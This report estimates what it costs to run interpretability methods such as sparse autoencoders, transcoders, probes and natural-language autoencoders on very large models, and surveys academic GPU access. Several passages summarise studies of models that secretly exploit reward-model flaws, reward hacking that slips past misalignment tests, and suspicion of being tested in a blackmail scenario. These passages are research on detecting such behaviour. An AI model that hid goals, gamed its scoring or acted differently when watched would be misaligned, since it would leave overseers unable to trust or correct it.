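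In newer comparisons, researchers or automated agents try to uncover something hidden in a model. Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracle on three kinds of secret-keeping models. In earlier work, the best interpretability tool was an SAE method for one secret and the logit lens for the other two. The oracle did better than those tools on all three. It named a secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the logit lens, and identified a hidden instruction 59% of the time, up from 52%. But only making the model continue a sentence such as "The secret is" still worked best on one of the three.

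Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared SAEs and NLAs more directly. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on documents about 52 invented flaws in reward models, which score answers during training. This version of Haiku had learned to secretly exploit most of the flaws, and an automated investigator had to find the reason for Haiku's odd behavior. The SAE and the NLA were trained at the same layer on general text that did not mention the flaws.

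The SAE did not reliably help in any version of the test. It had latents for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. The NLA let the investigator find the cause without access to the model's training data. But the NLA started as a copy of the model under investigation, so it had learned about the flaws from the same documents. In earlier work by other Anthropic researchers, an SAE trained on those documents did help, so its training text may explain much of the SAE's failure here.

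Methods that need less compute sometimes match or beat models that describe activations. Bauer and colleagues fine-tuned oracles on specific tasks but could not get them to beat simple linear probes. Bazzani and Mossing cite a study in which several activation-based methods, including NLAs, were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behavior. In their own tests, Qwen3-8B could identify a writer's native language more accurately from NLA descriptions than from the text, but Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone.

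*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) makes the best argument for a dictionary, which is that a probe can find only what the researcher already has labels for. For example, OpenAI researchers studying emergent misalignment compared SAE latents before and after fine-tuning a model on bad advice, and found that a latent for a "toxic persona" helped control the model's wider misbehavior. They did not have to guess beforehand that such a persona existed.

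NLAs are now an alternative for this use too. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the NLA descriptions showed that it had taken the user for a Russian speaker well before it switched languages. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. They doubt that anyone using an oracle would have thought to ask it the right question.

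Applying a dictionary to large amounts of text still takes far less compute than applying an NLA. Encoding one V3 activation with 131,072 latents takes about 1.9 billion operations, while describing it with an NLA based on V3 takes about 37 trillion. For a search through millions of tokens with no clear hypothesis, a small SAE trained on relevant text seems a reasonable choice. Once the search turns up an interesting latent, the researcher can label some examples and train a probe to check whether the property the latent suggests is really there.

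## What frontier labs have published

OpenAI and Anthropic have trained very large dictionaries on their own models. Their papers usually give the number of latents and often the number of training tokens, but not the model's width or the GPU-hours. Goodfire, an interpretability company, has trained dictionaries on open models, so the memory, disk and compute it needed are easier to estimate.

| Model and lab | Layers covered | Latents | Training tokens | Compute published | Main gaps |
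|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, OpenAI (2024) | One, five-sixths of the way through | 16 million | 40 billion | None | Model size and width |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic (2024) | One, in the middle | 1, 4 and 34 million | Not given | None | Model size and width, tokens |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic (2025) | All, with cross-layer transcoders | 300,000 to 30 million in total | 16 billion in the largest run | Estimates for two Gemma 2 models | Model size, width and number of layers |
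| DeepSeek R1, Goodfire (2025) | Layer 37 | 28,672 | Not given | None | Tokens |
| GPT-4o, OpenAI (2025) | One, in the middle | 2.1 million | 136 billion | None | Model size and width |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, Goodfire | One | Not given | 3 billion | 480 GPU-hours to produce the activations | Latents, GPU model |

### OpenAI's dictionaries for GPT-4 and GPT-4o

Gao and colleagues trained the GPT-4 dictionary on a layer near the end of the model, which they expected to contain many features without being too specialized for predicting the next token. They cut the text into 64-token pieces, so the dictionary probably lacks latents for anything that becomes clear only over a long document.

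To test the SAE, they replaced GPT-4's activations at that layer with the SAE's reconstructions. GPT-4 then predicted text as well as a model trained with 10% of its pretraining compute. The same SAE scored 98.2% on an older measure, which compares the damage from the SAE with the damage from setting the activations to zero. Zeroing them ruins the predictions so badly that even a poor SAE scores well.

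OpenAI released its code, a set of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for GPT-2 small and a website for browsing the GPT-4 latents. Releasing the weights of the GPT-4 SAE would have revealed GPT-4's width, because each latent's direction has one entry per dimension of the residual stream.

The appendix to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* gives the settings for the GPT-4o dictionary. It has 2.1 million latents, an eighth as many as the GPT-4 dictionary's 16 million, but OpenAI trained it on 3.4 times as many tokens, in pieces of 1,024. The GPT-4o run therefore used about 65,000 tokens per latent, compared with 2,500 for GPT-4. If the trend in Gao and colleagues' smaller runs continues at these sizes, the error should stop falling after 17 to 75 billion tokens for the GPT-4o dictionary and after roughly 60 to 290 billion for the GPT-4 one. The GPT-4 run was therefore probably too short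 to reach the lowest error possible at that size, while the GPT-4o run was long enough.

Estimating the cost of either run requires guessing the model's dimensions, so the next table uses those of DeepSeek V3 and Llama 405B as stand-ins. It assumes 40% utilization and the median H100 price in late 2026.

| | With V3's dimensions | With Llama 405B's dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: producing 40 billion activations | $8,000 | $88,000 |
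| GPT-4: training the SAE with dense code | $150,000 | $343,000 |
| GPT-4: training the SAE with perfect sparse kernels | $25,000 | $57,000 |
| GPT-4o: producing 136 billion activations | $27,000 | $300,000 |
| GPT-4o: training the SAE with dense code | $67,000 | $153,000 |
| GPT-4o: training the SAE with perfect sparse kernels | $11,000 | $25,000 |

These figures show what similar runs would cost today on models of known size. They are not estimates of OpenAI's spending, since neither model's dimensions are public. The cost of producing the activations is the most uncertain part because it depends on the number of active parameters, which differs by a factor of eleven between the two stand-ins, while their widths differ by a factor of only 2.3. OpenAI could have halved the cost of producing GPT-4o's activations by stopping each forward pass at the middle layer.

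With 16 million latents, the SAE's weights, gradients and optimizer state would take 3.7 TB of GPU memory at V3's width (46 H100s) and 8.4 TB at Llama's (105 H100s), before adding any data.

A lab can train a dictionary once and use it in many studies. OpenAI trained the GPT-4o dictionary on the base model and then applied it to later, fine-tuned versions without retraining it. In one test, OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. The resulting model scored 0% on the main test for misaligned answers, but the "toxic persona" latent was noticeably more active than in a comparison model. The researchers suggest that such a latent could give early warning of problems that the usual tests miss. Each such check requires only forward passes on a set of test prompts, which take very little compute compared with training the dictionary.

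### Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues chose the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet because they expected to find abstract concepts there. They used the residual stream partly because it is smaller than the vector inside the MLP and so requires less compute. Each of their three sparse autoencoders explained at least 65% of the variance, with fewer than 300 latents active per token on average.

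The dictionaries were so large because rarer concepts got their own latents only in larger dictionaries. About 65% of the latents in the largest SAE were dead. OpenAI later published methods for preventing dead latents, so a lab repeating the project now would probably need a much smaller dictionary to get the same number of working latents.

Templeton and colleagues say they withheld the model's size and left the units off certain plots because Claude 3 Sonnet is proprietary, for both safety and competitive reasons. Without the width and the number of training tokens, nobody outside Anthropic can calculate the total cost of the dictionaries, only a rate per token and per unit of width. The SAE does not subtract a bias from its input, so training takes 10*dM* operations per token. With 34 million latents and 40% utilization, every billion tokens would take about 233 H100-hours, or $910, for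 each 1,000 entries of width. At V3's width, that comes to $6,500 per billion tokens.

Before training the largest SAE, the team also trained many others to find the best combination of dictionary size and training length, and then tested different learning rates. The paper does not report how much compute this search took. A group that copies the published settings can avoid some of the search, but it still needs at least a few trial runs because the best learning rate depends on the compute budget.

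### Cross-layer transcoders for Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) moved from single-layer dictionaries to cross-layer transcoders that cover a whole model. They trained several on Claude 3.5 Haiku and several on an 18-layer research model, and used them to make attribution graphs.

The transcoders only approximate a model's MLPs. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the research model's MLPs with their largest transcoder, which has 10 million latents, the modified model's most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases. This was a fairly hard test, because they had left out tokens that the original model got wrong or predicted with high confidence. To study a single prompt, they add the missing part of each MLP's output back as an error term. The final answer then matches the original model's exactly, but some of the computation remains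 unexplained.

Anthropic's "Circuit Tracing" estimates the compute needed to train cross-layer transcoders for two of Google's open models, assuming the software reaches 50% of the GPU's nominal speed. It does not report the compute used to train the transcoder for Haiku.

| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Latents across all layers | 2 million | 5 million |
| Training tokens | 1 billion | 3 billion |
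| Operations, Anthropic's estimate | 3.8 × 10^20 | 6.9 × 10^21 |
| Operations, from the parameter formula | 4.0 × 10^20 | 7.3 × 10^21 |
| H100-hours at 50% utilization | 210 | 3,844 |
| Cost at the median price | $820 | $15,100 |
| H100-hours at 75 trillion operations per second | 1,410 | 25,600 |
| Cost at the median price | $5,500 | $100,000 |
| Training memory at 16 bytes per parameter | 1.1 TB | 6.5 TB |

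The fourth row is based on six operations per token for each parameter in the transcoder's encoders and decoders. The results are within about 6% of Anthropic's estimates, which is some reassurance that the same formula works for larger models.

The assumed speed is much less reliable. At 50% utilization, each H100 would perform about 500 trillion operations per second, whereas the CLT-Forge run on Llama 3.2 1B implies about 75 trillion. A group using existing public code should probably budget closer to $100,000 than $15,000 for the 9B model, unless it also uses sparse kernels.

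Going from the 2B model to the 9B model increases the compute by a factor of 18. The plan for the 9B model has 2.5 times as many latents and three times as many tokens. Each latent's direction vectors also have 1.6 times as many dimensions, and each latent writes to more layers. The transcoder for Gemma 2 9B would have about 400 billion parameters, almost as many as Llama 405B.

Haiku's largest transcoder had six times as many latents as the one planned for Gemma 2 9B and was trained on 5.3 times as many tokens. If Haiku had the same width and number of layers as Gemma 2 9B, training its transcoder would take 32 times as much compute as training Gemma's, or about 123,000 H100-hours and $482,000 at 50% utilization. With V3's width and layers, it would take about 367,000 H100-hours and $1.4 million. Haiku's dimensions are unknown, so the actual compute and cost could be outside this range.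 Both estimates assume training without sparse kernels, which Ameisen and colleagues say they had not implemented.

For the same amount of arithmetic on each GPU, training a cross-layer transcoder also requires the GPUs to exchange L times as much data as training separate transcoders, where L is the number of layers. Ameisen and colleagues suggested avoiding most of this traffic by dividing the decoder by output entries, and Zhuo and colleagues later did this for Qwen3-8B.

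The team stored activations from every layer on a distributed file system before training. At V3's width and number of layers, saving the input and output of every MLP for 16 billion tokens would take 28 PB, which would cost $640,000 a month in object storage. A group with less disk space would have to delete activations as training proceeds.

Ameisen and colleagues also found that training without shuffling gave significantly worse results. This result is stronger evidence for shuffling than the tests on a one-layer model. They shuffled individual tokens but suspected a partial shuffle would work just as well, so shuffling in buckets still seems reasonable.

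The researchers found that, for the same training compute, cross-layer transcoders did as well as or better than separate transcoders for each layer, depending on the measure. Each latent in a cross-layer transcoder takes more compute, but far fewer are needed in total, which makes up for the difference. They still expect separate transcoders, or even the model's own neurons, to give useful results. Separate transcoders seem the better place to start for a group with a small budget, since they are easier to split across GPUs and to train one at a time.

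Once the transcoder exists, attribution graphs for short prompts take little compute. With about 100 active latents per token, a 20-token prompt needs about 2,000 backward passes. For a model of Llama's size, these take about 80 GPU-seconds at Meta's training speed. The compute grows with the square of the prompt's length, so a 1,000-token prompt would take 56 H200-hours, or about $260. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes avoid this by starting from the output and tracing only the latents with the most influence.

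Anthropic later released code for making these graphs for open models, which it announced in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). The code saves other groups much of the programming, but they still need transcoders for the model they want to study.

### Anthropic's newer methods

The labs' more recent work adds little information about compute. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained natural language autoencoders on Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 and the open model Gemma 3 27B, but they give a training time only for Gemma, 576 H100-hours. They warn that training may be prohibitively expensive at frontier scale. The Gemma figure cannot be scaled up to Opus without knowing that model's size and how long Anthropic trained its autoencoder.

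Anthropic probably saves a lot of compute by reusing autoencoders across versions of a Claude model. The team usually trains an autoencoder on an early version and finds that it also seems to work on related versions. The team did not study this carefully, but if the result holds, a lab can train one autoencoder during a model's development and keep using it as the model changes.

Generating the descriptions is expensive enough to affect the experiments. To check Opus 4.6's activations for unstated suspicion that it was being tested, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described them at 50 random tokens of each transcript, which means generating about 25,000 tokens per transcript. With a model like V3 on eight H200s, this would cost about $0.18 per transcript, or $180 for a thousand.

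In a test where Opus could blackmail someone, the descriptions detected suspicion less often than Opus openly expressed it. The relevant passage was a small part of a response thousands of tokens long, and the 50 randomly sampled tokens often fell elsewhere. Concentrating the samples around suspicious passages might work better than choosing them at random.

Anthropic's Jacobian lens needs much less compute. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* describes it as feasible even on frontier models. The cost formula also applies to closed models, but it requires the model's width and active parameter count, which only the lab that owns the model knows.

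### Goodfire's dictionaries for DeepSeek R1

In April 2025, Goodfire released two SAEs for R1. *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* describes them as the first public SAEs for a model of that size. Goodfire trained one for general reasoning on a custom dataset, which it also published, and one for mathematics on the public dataset OpenR1-Math. It had earlier released an SAE for Llama 3.3 70B, trained on layer 50.

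Both SAEs come from layer 37 of R1's 61 layers. The settings file in *DeepSeek-R1-SAE-l37* gives the mathematics SAE four latents per entry of the residual stream, or 28,672 in total, with 128 active per token. It has 411 million parameters and takes 1.6 GB in 32-bit precision, so it runs easily on a laptop. Using it on new text, however, requires first running R1 to get the activations, which a laptop can't easily do.

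Goodfire therefore also released databases of the passages that activate each latent most strongly. A researcher without GPUs can use them to work out what a latent probably responds to, look for latents related to a topic and compare the two dictionaries. The researcher would still need to run R1 to measure how often a latent is active on other text, or to see how changing its value affects what R1 does.

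Goodfire does not say how many tokens it used, so the total cost is unknown. Training a dictionary of this size on a billion tokens would take about 3 H100-hours, or $12, at 23% utilization. Producing the activations would cost about $730 at the speed Goodfire later reached with Kimi K2, if it used H200s. If R1 first had to write the reasoning texts, generating a billion tokens at 1,400 per second would add about $7,300. A dictionary this small may need far fewer tokens. At the ratio Koriagin and colleagues found for an 8-billion-parameter model, about 34 million different activations would be enough, and producing them would cost $25.

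Users of the dictionaries may need time to experiment with steering, because R1 behaved differently from the models Goodfire had worked with before. Steering failed from the start of R1's reasoning and worked only after the model had written an opening phrase such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about". More than 95% of R1's English reasoning texts begin with "Okay,", and Goodfire suspects that the model treats this opening almost as part of the prompt.

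Unexpectedly, as the strength of some latents increased, R1 first changed its behavior as intended, then returned to its original behavior, and only after that became incoherent. Testing a latent at only one high strength could therefore lead a researcher to discard a useful one. Testing more strengths and starting points takes little compute compared with training a dictionary, but R1 generates many reasoning tokens for each answer.

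Goodfire first uploaded the wrong file for one of the SAEs in this release and replaced it on April 17. It's worth measuring a downloaded SAE's reconstruction error on a few thousand tokens before using it, which would catch a mistake like this in minutes.

### Later dictionaries for open models

Goodfire's next dictionary at this scale was for the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 Thinking. Producing the activations took 480 GPU-hours, which would cost about $2,200 on H200s. Goodfire does not give the number of latents. Training on the 3 billion activations would take about 41 H100-hours and cost $160 with 131,072 latents, or cost about $1,300 with a million. Storing the compressed activations for a month would add about $760, for a total of roughly $3,100 to $4,300.

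Goodfire used its dictionary for Kimi K2 to steer the model in the middle of its reasoning, and could change the steering strength as the model generated text. But Goodfire's list of released models includes dictionaries for R1 and not for Kimi K2, so other researchers would have to generate the activations and train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) themselves.

The R1 dictionaries still seem to be the only ones for a model above 100 billion parameters that anyone can download. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares five public collections for Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. None covers a model that large. Google DeepMind's latest collection, presented in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, covers models up to 27 billion parameters. Researchers have published Jacobian lenses rather than dictionaries for newer open models above 100 billion parameters, such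 as Inkling and Kimi K3.

The most extensive recent collection from a Chinese group is *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which has SAEs for every layer of seven Qwen models. The largest of the seven models is a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters. Its widest SAEs have about 131,000 latents each, or 5.2 million across its 40 layers. Because the model's activation vectors have only 2,048 entries, these 40 SAEs have about 21 billion parameters in total, compared with 15 billion in a single SAE with a million latents for V3.

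Alibaba's largest Qwen3.5 model is more than ten times as big. It has 397 billion parameters and uses 17 billion of them per token, according to SemiAnalysis. At one byte per parameter, it would fit on eight H100s. Producing 8 billion activations from one layer would take about 190 H100-hours and cost $740 at Meta's training speed, or about $2,200 at a third of that speed. GPU prices are therefore probably not why the model has no public dictionary, at least for a single layer.

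## What academic groups can afford

Academic groups that want to study a model above 100 billion parameters usually run short of GPU memory before GPU time. Four A100s can't hold DeepSeek V3, but in a week they can do about 90 times the arithmetic needed for the $14 probe study on V3. The hard part is getting eight or more large GPUs at once, even for an afternoon.

### The GPUs that academics have

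The most detailed survey of academic GPU access is *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024), which dates from April 2024. In it, 50 researchers at 35 institutions reported which GPUs they could use for a single project. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Some could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. The most common GPUs were the RTX 3090 (24 GB), the A6000 (48 GB) and the A100 (80 GB), and only 10% of respondents had access to H100s.

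Khandelwal and colleagues recruited a small sample through Twitter, Slack and word of mouth, and about 60% of the respondents were PhD students. But in November 2026, *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* still relied on a 2024 survey with the same results, so there is probably no better survey.

*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) compiled data on the hardware reported in language-processing papers. Among the 2025 papers that gave a GPU count, 35.9% used one or two GPUs and 11.7% used nine or more. The median reported capacity was 1,248 trillion operations per second, the nominal speed of four A100s. Papers with industry authors reported more capacity, so the median for purely academic papers is probably lower.

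Some researchers have far more than four GPUs. In the 2023 survey *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research*, which covered academia and industry, 15 participants had access to 85.6% of about 11,200 GPUs. More than half of all participants had been unable to run an experiment because they lacked compute.

Four 80 GB A100s have 320 GB of memory, which is plenty for Llama 3.1 70B in BF16 but less than half of what V3 needs in FP8. Even eight can't hold V3 in FP8 or Llama 405B in BF16, so a group with A100s has to split either model across machines. In Khandelwal and colleagues' survey, 41% of respondents said their institution's cluster didn't support this.

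Academic groups may face obstacles other than hardware. In *Resource Democratization*, Gelles and colleagues surveyed more than 500 AI researchers and found that they were more concerned about talent and data than about compute. Researchers who already used a lot of compute were the exception, and said they needed more. Research on very large models requires both GPUs and people who can write hooks for a model split across multiple GPUs.

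Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found that 60.6% of the interpretability papers they counted from February 2023 onward used models scoring below 40% on MMLU. The shortage of memory probably helps explain this. They took their 184 papers from a literature survey published in 2024, so the count predates V3, and nobody seems to have repeated it. A new count would probably give a lower percentage even if no group had bought more GPUs, because even a small model like Llama 3.1 8B scores well above 40%.

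### Buying, borrowing and applying

Buying a server makes sense for a group that will keep it busy. Khandelwal and colleagues price a server with eight 80 GB A100s at under $200,000, compared with about $650,000 to reserve one on AWS for five years. At the November 2026 median price, eight A100s rent for $15.52 an hour, so buying becomes cheaper than renting after about 12,900 hours, or 18 months of nonstop use. Electricity and staff costs would lengthen that period. The server would also be too small for V3, so a group that needs V3 for a few days a month would do better to rent eight H200s.

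Most academics can't afford to rent GPUs. In the 2024 survey, 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. They relied on their institutions' clusters instead. One respondent reported waiting two to three days for GPUs, and another said waits were much longer near deadlines.

National facilities lend much larger machines for free. The next table gives rough award sizes for planning, based on calls up to 2025. The terms change often, so a group should check the current call before designing a project around these figures.

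| Route | Planning value for one award | Hardware | Difficulty with a very large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| University cluster | Four GPUs for several days | Mostly A100s, A6000s and RTX 3090s | Too little memory, and often no jobs across machines |
| UK AI Research Resource, smallest tier | Up to 10,000 GPU-hours | Isambard-AI, with four 96 GB GH200s per node | V3 in FP8 needs two nodes, Llama in BF16 needs three |
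| EuroHPC, the European supercomputing program | 5,000 GPU-hours for a first project, 50,000 or more for a large one | Varies by machine | Code may need changes for AMD GPUs |
| Argonne National Laboratory, largest awards | Hundreds of thousands of node-hours | Polaris, with four 40 GB A100s per node | Llama in BF16 needs at least six nodes |
| US programs NAIRR and ACCESS | Credits, 400,000 in the smallest ACCESS tier | Many machines, including Delta in Illinois | The number of GPU-hours depends on the machine |

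The EuroHPC tiers in the table are for companies, and academics usually apply through separate scientific calls. At the median H100 price, 10,000 GPU-hours would cost $39,200, so even a small award is worth more than most groups could spend on rental.

Pettyjohn and colleagues probably used such a facility for OmniLens. Three of them list Argonne as an affiliation, and the machines they used match the design of Polaris, Argonne's supercomputer.

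Supercomputers run jobs from a queue and stop them at a fixed time limit. This arrangement suits long runs that save their progress, but it makes interactive work awkward because every new job has to load the model again. Many centers also forbid Docker, the usual way to package software, because it can give users too much control over a shared machine, so a group may have to repackage its software in another format first.

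Access to these machines is uneven. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* reports that R1 universities, the most research-intensive category in the US, accounted for about 71% of users of US national computing resources from 2014 to 2023, and roughly three-quarters of the computing time. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that public efforts are likely to improve access to compute but unlikely to do much to narrow the gap in AI research and development. However, interpretability researchers who use existing models don't need to match a company's total compute. A few thousand GPU-hours are enough for many useful projects on V3.

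Cloud credits can fill a gap between awards, but they buy less GPU time than the same amount of cash. At AWS's reservation rates before October 2026, $5,000 in credits would pay for roughly 730 to 840 H200-hours, while $5,000 in cash would buy about 1,085 at the median rental price.

### How NDIF shares a loaded model

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) loads large models on its own GPUs and lets many researchers use the same copy. Keeping eight H200s running for a year would cost about $323,000 at the median price, which few groups could justify for experiments that take seconds. Northeastern University developed NDIF with the supercomputing center at the University of Illinois, and the US National Science Foundation funds it.

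A researcher writes the experiment on an ordinary laptop with NNsight. The library creates an empty copy of the model, with all the layers but no weights, so the code can refer to layer 100 of Llama 405B without loading the model. NNsight then sends the experiment to NDIF. According to a guide from NNsight, NDIF checks the user's key, puts the request in that model's queue, runs it, and returns only the values the researcher marked for saving.

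The researcher can also group several forward passes into one request. For example, to patch an activation from one prompt into another, the researcher can capture the vector in the first pass and use it in the second. The vector stays on NDIF's machines, and the researcher waits in the queue only once.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared the speed of NDIF with that of their own cluster node, using a batch of 32 prompts and models of up to 66 billion parameters. On the node, loading time grew almost in proportion to the model's size. Using NDIF avoided the loading time and added a roughly constant communication delay, so it was faster overall for models of 3 billion parameters or more. The tests used a private setup, so they didn't measure how long researchers wait on the public service.

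### What NDIF offers now

In June 2026, NDIF's home page, *Cracking open AI's black box*, listed two models above 100 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek R1. Both were marked "warm", while the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 were "hot". NDIF had one machine with eight H200s and six with four A40s (48 GB each). The H200s can't hold both large models at once, because Llama in BF16 and R1 in FP8 together need 1,483 GB and the machine has 1,128 GB. "Warm" therefore presumably means that NDIF loads the model on request. NNsight has a command that lists which models are available, and it's worth running before planning work that depends on one of them.

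Researchers may also be able to use other models through NDIF. In autumn 2025, NDIF (2025) invited researchers to test a system for swapping models in and out, and planned to let users deploy any model from Hugging Face. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* now advertises deployment on demand, including checkpoints saved during a model's training. A model must still fit in the H200 machine's memory. GLM-5 in FP8 would fit, but Kimi K3 would not, because its 2.8 trillion parameters would take 1.4 TB even at four bits each.

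All of this is free. NDIF's *Get Started* describes the models as open for public use, but *The Fabric* says the NSF-funded hardware is limited to research and educational users who have a US affiliation or a US collaborator. A group elsewhere should ask first or find a US coauthor. People who don't want to write code can use Workbench, a web application.

NDIF has several limits that matter for large models:

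- **Gradients.** NNsight can run backward passes. With Llama in BF16, ordinary research code and FlashAttention, the H200 machine has room for a sequence of roughly 1,200 tokens if nobody else is using the memory. R1 is less certain, because NDIF is probably serving it in FP8, which may not support gradients. A ten-token test would settle this.
- **Weights.** Because users share one copy, NDIF blocks direct access to the parameters and allows only operations on an approved list. A researcher can imitate a change to the weights by changing activations, but can't fine-tune the shared model.
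- **Data transfer.** Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues used a 60 MB-per-second connection in one test. At that speed, saving one layer of V3 for the last token of 10,000 transcripts takes 2.4 seconds to download. Saving every token of those transcripts takes 40 minutes, and a billion tokens would take almost three days.
- **Run time.** NDIF built the service for short tasks, some lasting a fraction of a second. Running a billion tokens through R1 would occupy its only H200 machine for about 20 hours at the speed that Goodfire reached with Kimi K2. A group should contact NDIF before sending anything that takes more than a few minutes.

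NDIF is therefore well suited to finding a promising layer, trying a steering vector or patching activations on a few hundred prompts. Training a dictionary on NDIF would be impractical, even though the training loop can be written in NNsight.

Other academic services host very large models for generating text. *Available Models*, from the US National Research Platform (NRP), lists a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model, GLM-5 and a trillion-parameter Kimi model, although the last two are still under evaluation. Jetstream's *Inference Service Overview* lists gpt-oss-120b, but the service removed DeepSeek R1 in May 2026. Researchers can use services like these to generate the transcripts for a probe study, and then need rented GPUs for only one forward pass.

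### The European pilot

A similar service in Europe, eDIF, has so far been too small for either running example. *eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany from May 12 to June 25, 2025. The main server had eight A6000s, with 384 GB of GPU memory in total. The 16 researchers chosen from 29 applicants mostly used GPT-2 and an 8-billion-parameter model.

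The largest model on that server was a 70-billion-parameter Llama that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. Heithoff and colleagues sometimes shorten its name to "DeepSeek-R1-70B", but it is a different model from the 671-billion-parameter R1. The Llama took up five of the eight GPUs, and no other model could use their leftover memory. One model above 100 billion parameters, Llama 4 Maverick, ran separately from the main service, on a partner university's machine with eight MI300Xs.

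A university running such a service itself would face the kinds of problems the pilot had. Downloading activations took up to 30 minutes. Models split across several GPUs sometimes crashed, and the server did not support training dictionaries remotely. Job time limits on the partner's supercomputer prevented the team from keeping a model permanently available. Still, the server handled more than 700 requests on its busiest day, and the few participants who gave feedback all wanted to keep using it.

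After the pilot, the universities kept the Ansbach server running for selected users and were negotiating access to H200s at Heilbronn University. Until the H200s are available, a European group that wants to study these models will probably need a US collaborator for NDIF, a EuroHPC or national award, or a rented machine.

### Three projects priced

The estimates below use the report's formulas, median GPU prices from November 2026, and a storage price of $23 per terabyte per month. The probe study is the earlier example with 10,000 transcripts, priced for both models. The two SAE projects use 131,072 latents per layer and store all their activations for a month.

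| Project | GPUs | GPU-hours | Disk | Cost | Binding limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe study, V3 | 8 H200 | 2.3 | 0.14 TB | $14 | GPU memory |
| Probe study, Llama | 8 H200 | 6.5 | 0.33 TB | $38 | GPU memory |
| One SAE, 1 billion tokens, V3 | 8 H200, then 1 H100 | 172 | 14 TB | $1,100 | GPU time for the model |
| One SAE, 1 billion tokens, Llama | 8 H200, then 1 H100 | 594 | 33 TB | $3,500 | GPU time for the model |
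| SAEs at all 61 layers, 8 billion tokens, V3 | 8 H200, then 10 H100 | 7,900 | 7.0 PB | $193,000 | Disk |
| SAEs at all 126 layers, 8 billion tokens, Llama | 8 H200, then 43 H100 | 35,900 | 33 PB | $903,000 | Disk |

These estimates assume that V3 runs at Goodfire's speed for Kimi K2 and that Llama runs at the speed Meta reached in training. The Llama figures are therefore more optimistic. At a third of Meta's speed, the single Llama SAE would cost about $8,700 instead of $3,500.

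**The probe study** is affordable for almost any group that can get the GPUs. NDIF is the natural choice for selecting layers and testing the code. To process all 10 million tokens, the researcher can either send the transcripts to NDIF in small batches and save only the activations at each transcript's last token, or rent eight H200s for a day for $295, which leaves several hours for fixing mistakes. The group can train the probe on its own computers.

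**The single SAE** needs about 20 hours for V3 and 70 for Llama on eight H200s, which is too long for NDIF. Any of the GPU-hour awards in the earlier table would cover it. A group that rents GPUs can move the activations to its own cluster and train the SAE there on one 80 GB A100. At 23% utilization, training would take about 44 hours for V3 and 100 for Llama.

Moving the data out of a commercial cloud may cost more than producing it. At AWS's long-standing list price of about $0.09 per gigabyte, downloading 14 TB would cost about $1,300, compared with $730 for the GPU time. The group could ask about an academic waiver or avoid the download by training the SAE in the same data center.

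Reusing activations would reduce all of these costs. If 160 million different activations are enough for a dictionary of this size, as Koriagin and colleagues found for an 8-billion-parameter model, the single SAE would cost about $220 for V3 and $660 for Llama. Downloading 2.3 TB of V3 activations would cost about $200 more.

SAEs at every layer need few GPU-hours compared with what public awards provide. The V3 version would fit within 10,000 GPU-hours and the Llama version within 50,000, if the facility's GPUs are about as fast as an H100. But a facility is unlikely to give one group 7 PB of disk, let alone 33 PB, so the project has to be changed to use less disk.

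| Design, with 131,072 latents per layer | V3 disk | V3 cost | Llama disk | Llama cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every layer, 8 billion tokens, stored for a month | 7.0 PB | $193,000 | 33 PB | $903,000 |
| Every layer, 8 billion tokens, streamed | None | $44,000 | None | $160,000 |
| Every layer, 160 million activations used eight times | 140 TB | $7,500 | 661 TB | $35,300 |
| Four layers, 160 million activations used eight times | 9.2 TB | $600 | 21 TB | $1,500 |

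Streaming activations avoids storing them on disk but needs all the GPUs at once. For V3, one machine with eight H200s would send 12 GB of activations per second to 61 H100s, one per layer, for almost a week, and a failure in one part could stall the rest. For Llama, two machines with eight H200s each would supply 126 H100s for 12 days. A national facility could provide this hardware, but a group with no experience of large distributed jobs should not make streaming at this scale its first project.

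The last two rows use much shorter training runs, and reusing so few activations could miss rare features. Training dictionaries at four layers of V3 for $600 still seems a far better first project than trying to cover the whole model. If the dictionaries are useful, the group can apply for an award with its own measurements of speed and quality.

### An order of decisions

A group with a fixed budget can avoid most large expenses by making the cheap decisions first:

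1. Look for the behavior in a model that fits on the GPUs the group already has. If Llama 3.1 70B shows it, four A100s are enough.
2. If only a larger model will do, prefer a mixture of experts. A single SAE costs about a third as much on V3 as on Llama 405B.
3. Try a few hundred prompts on NDIF, using the logit lens, patching or a steering vector.
4. Capture every layer for about 100,000 tokens, train small probes on them and choose one to four layers.
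5. If the group can label the property it wants to detect, train a probe and stop there unless it fails. Consider a dictionary if the aim is to find something unexpected.
6. Rent the full machine for an hour, time the actual code, and multiply. The estimates in the tables could easily be wrong by a factor of three.
7. Decide between rental and a public award, and keep at least half of the budget for evaluation and repeated runs.

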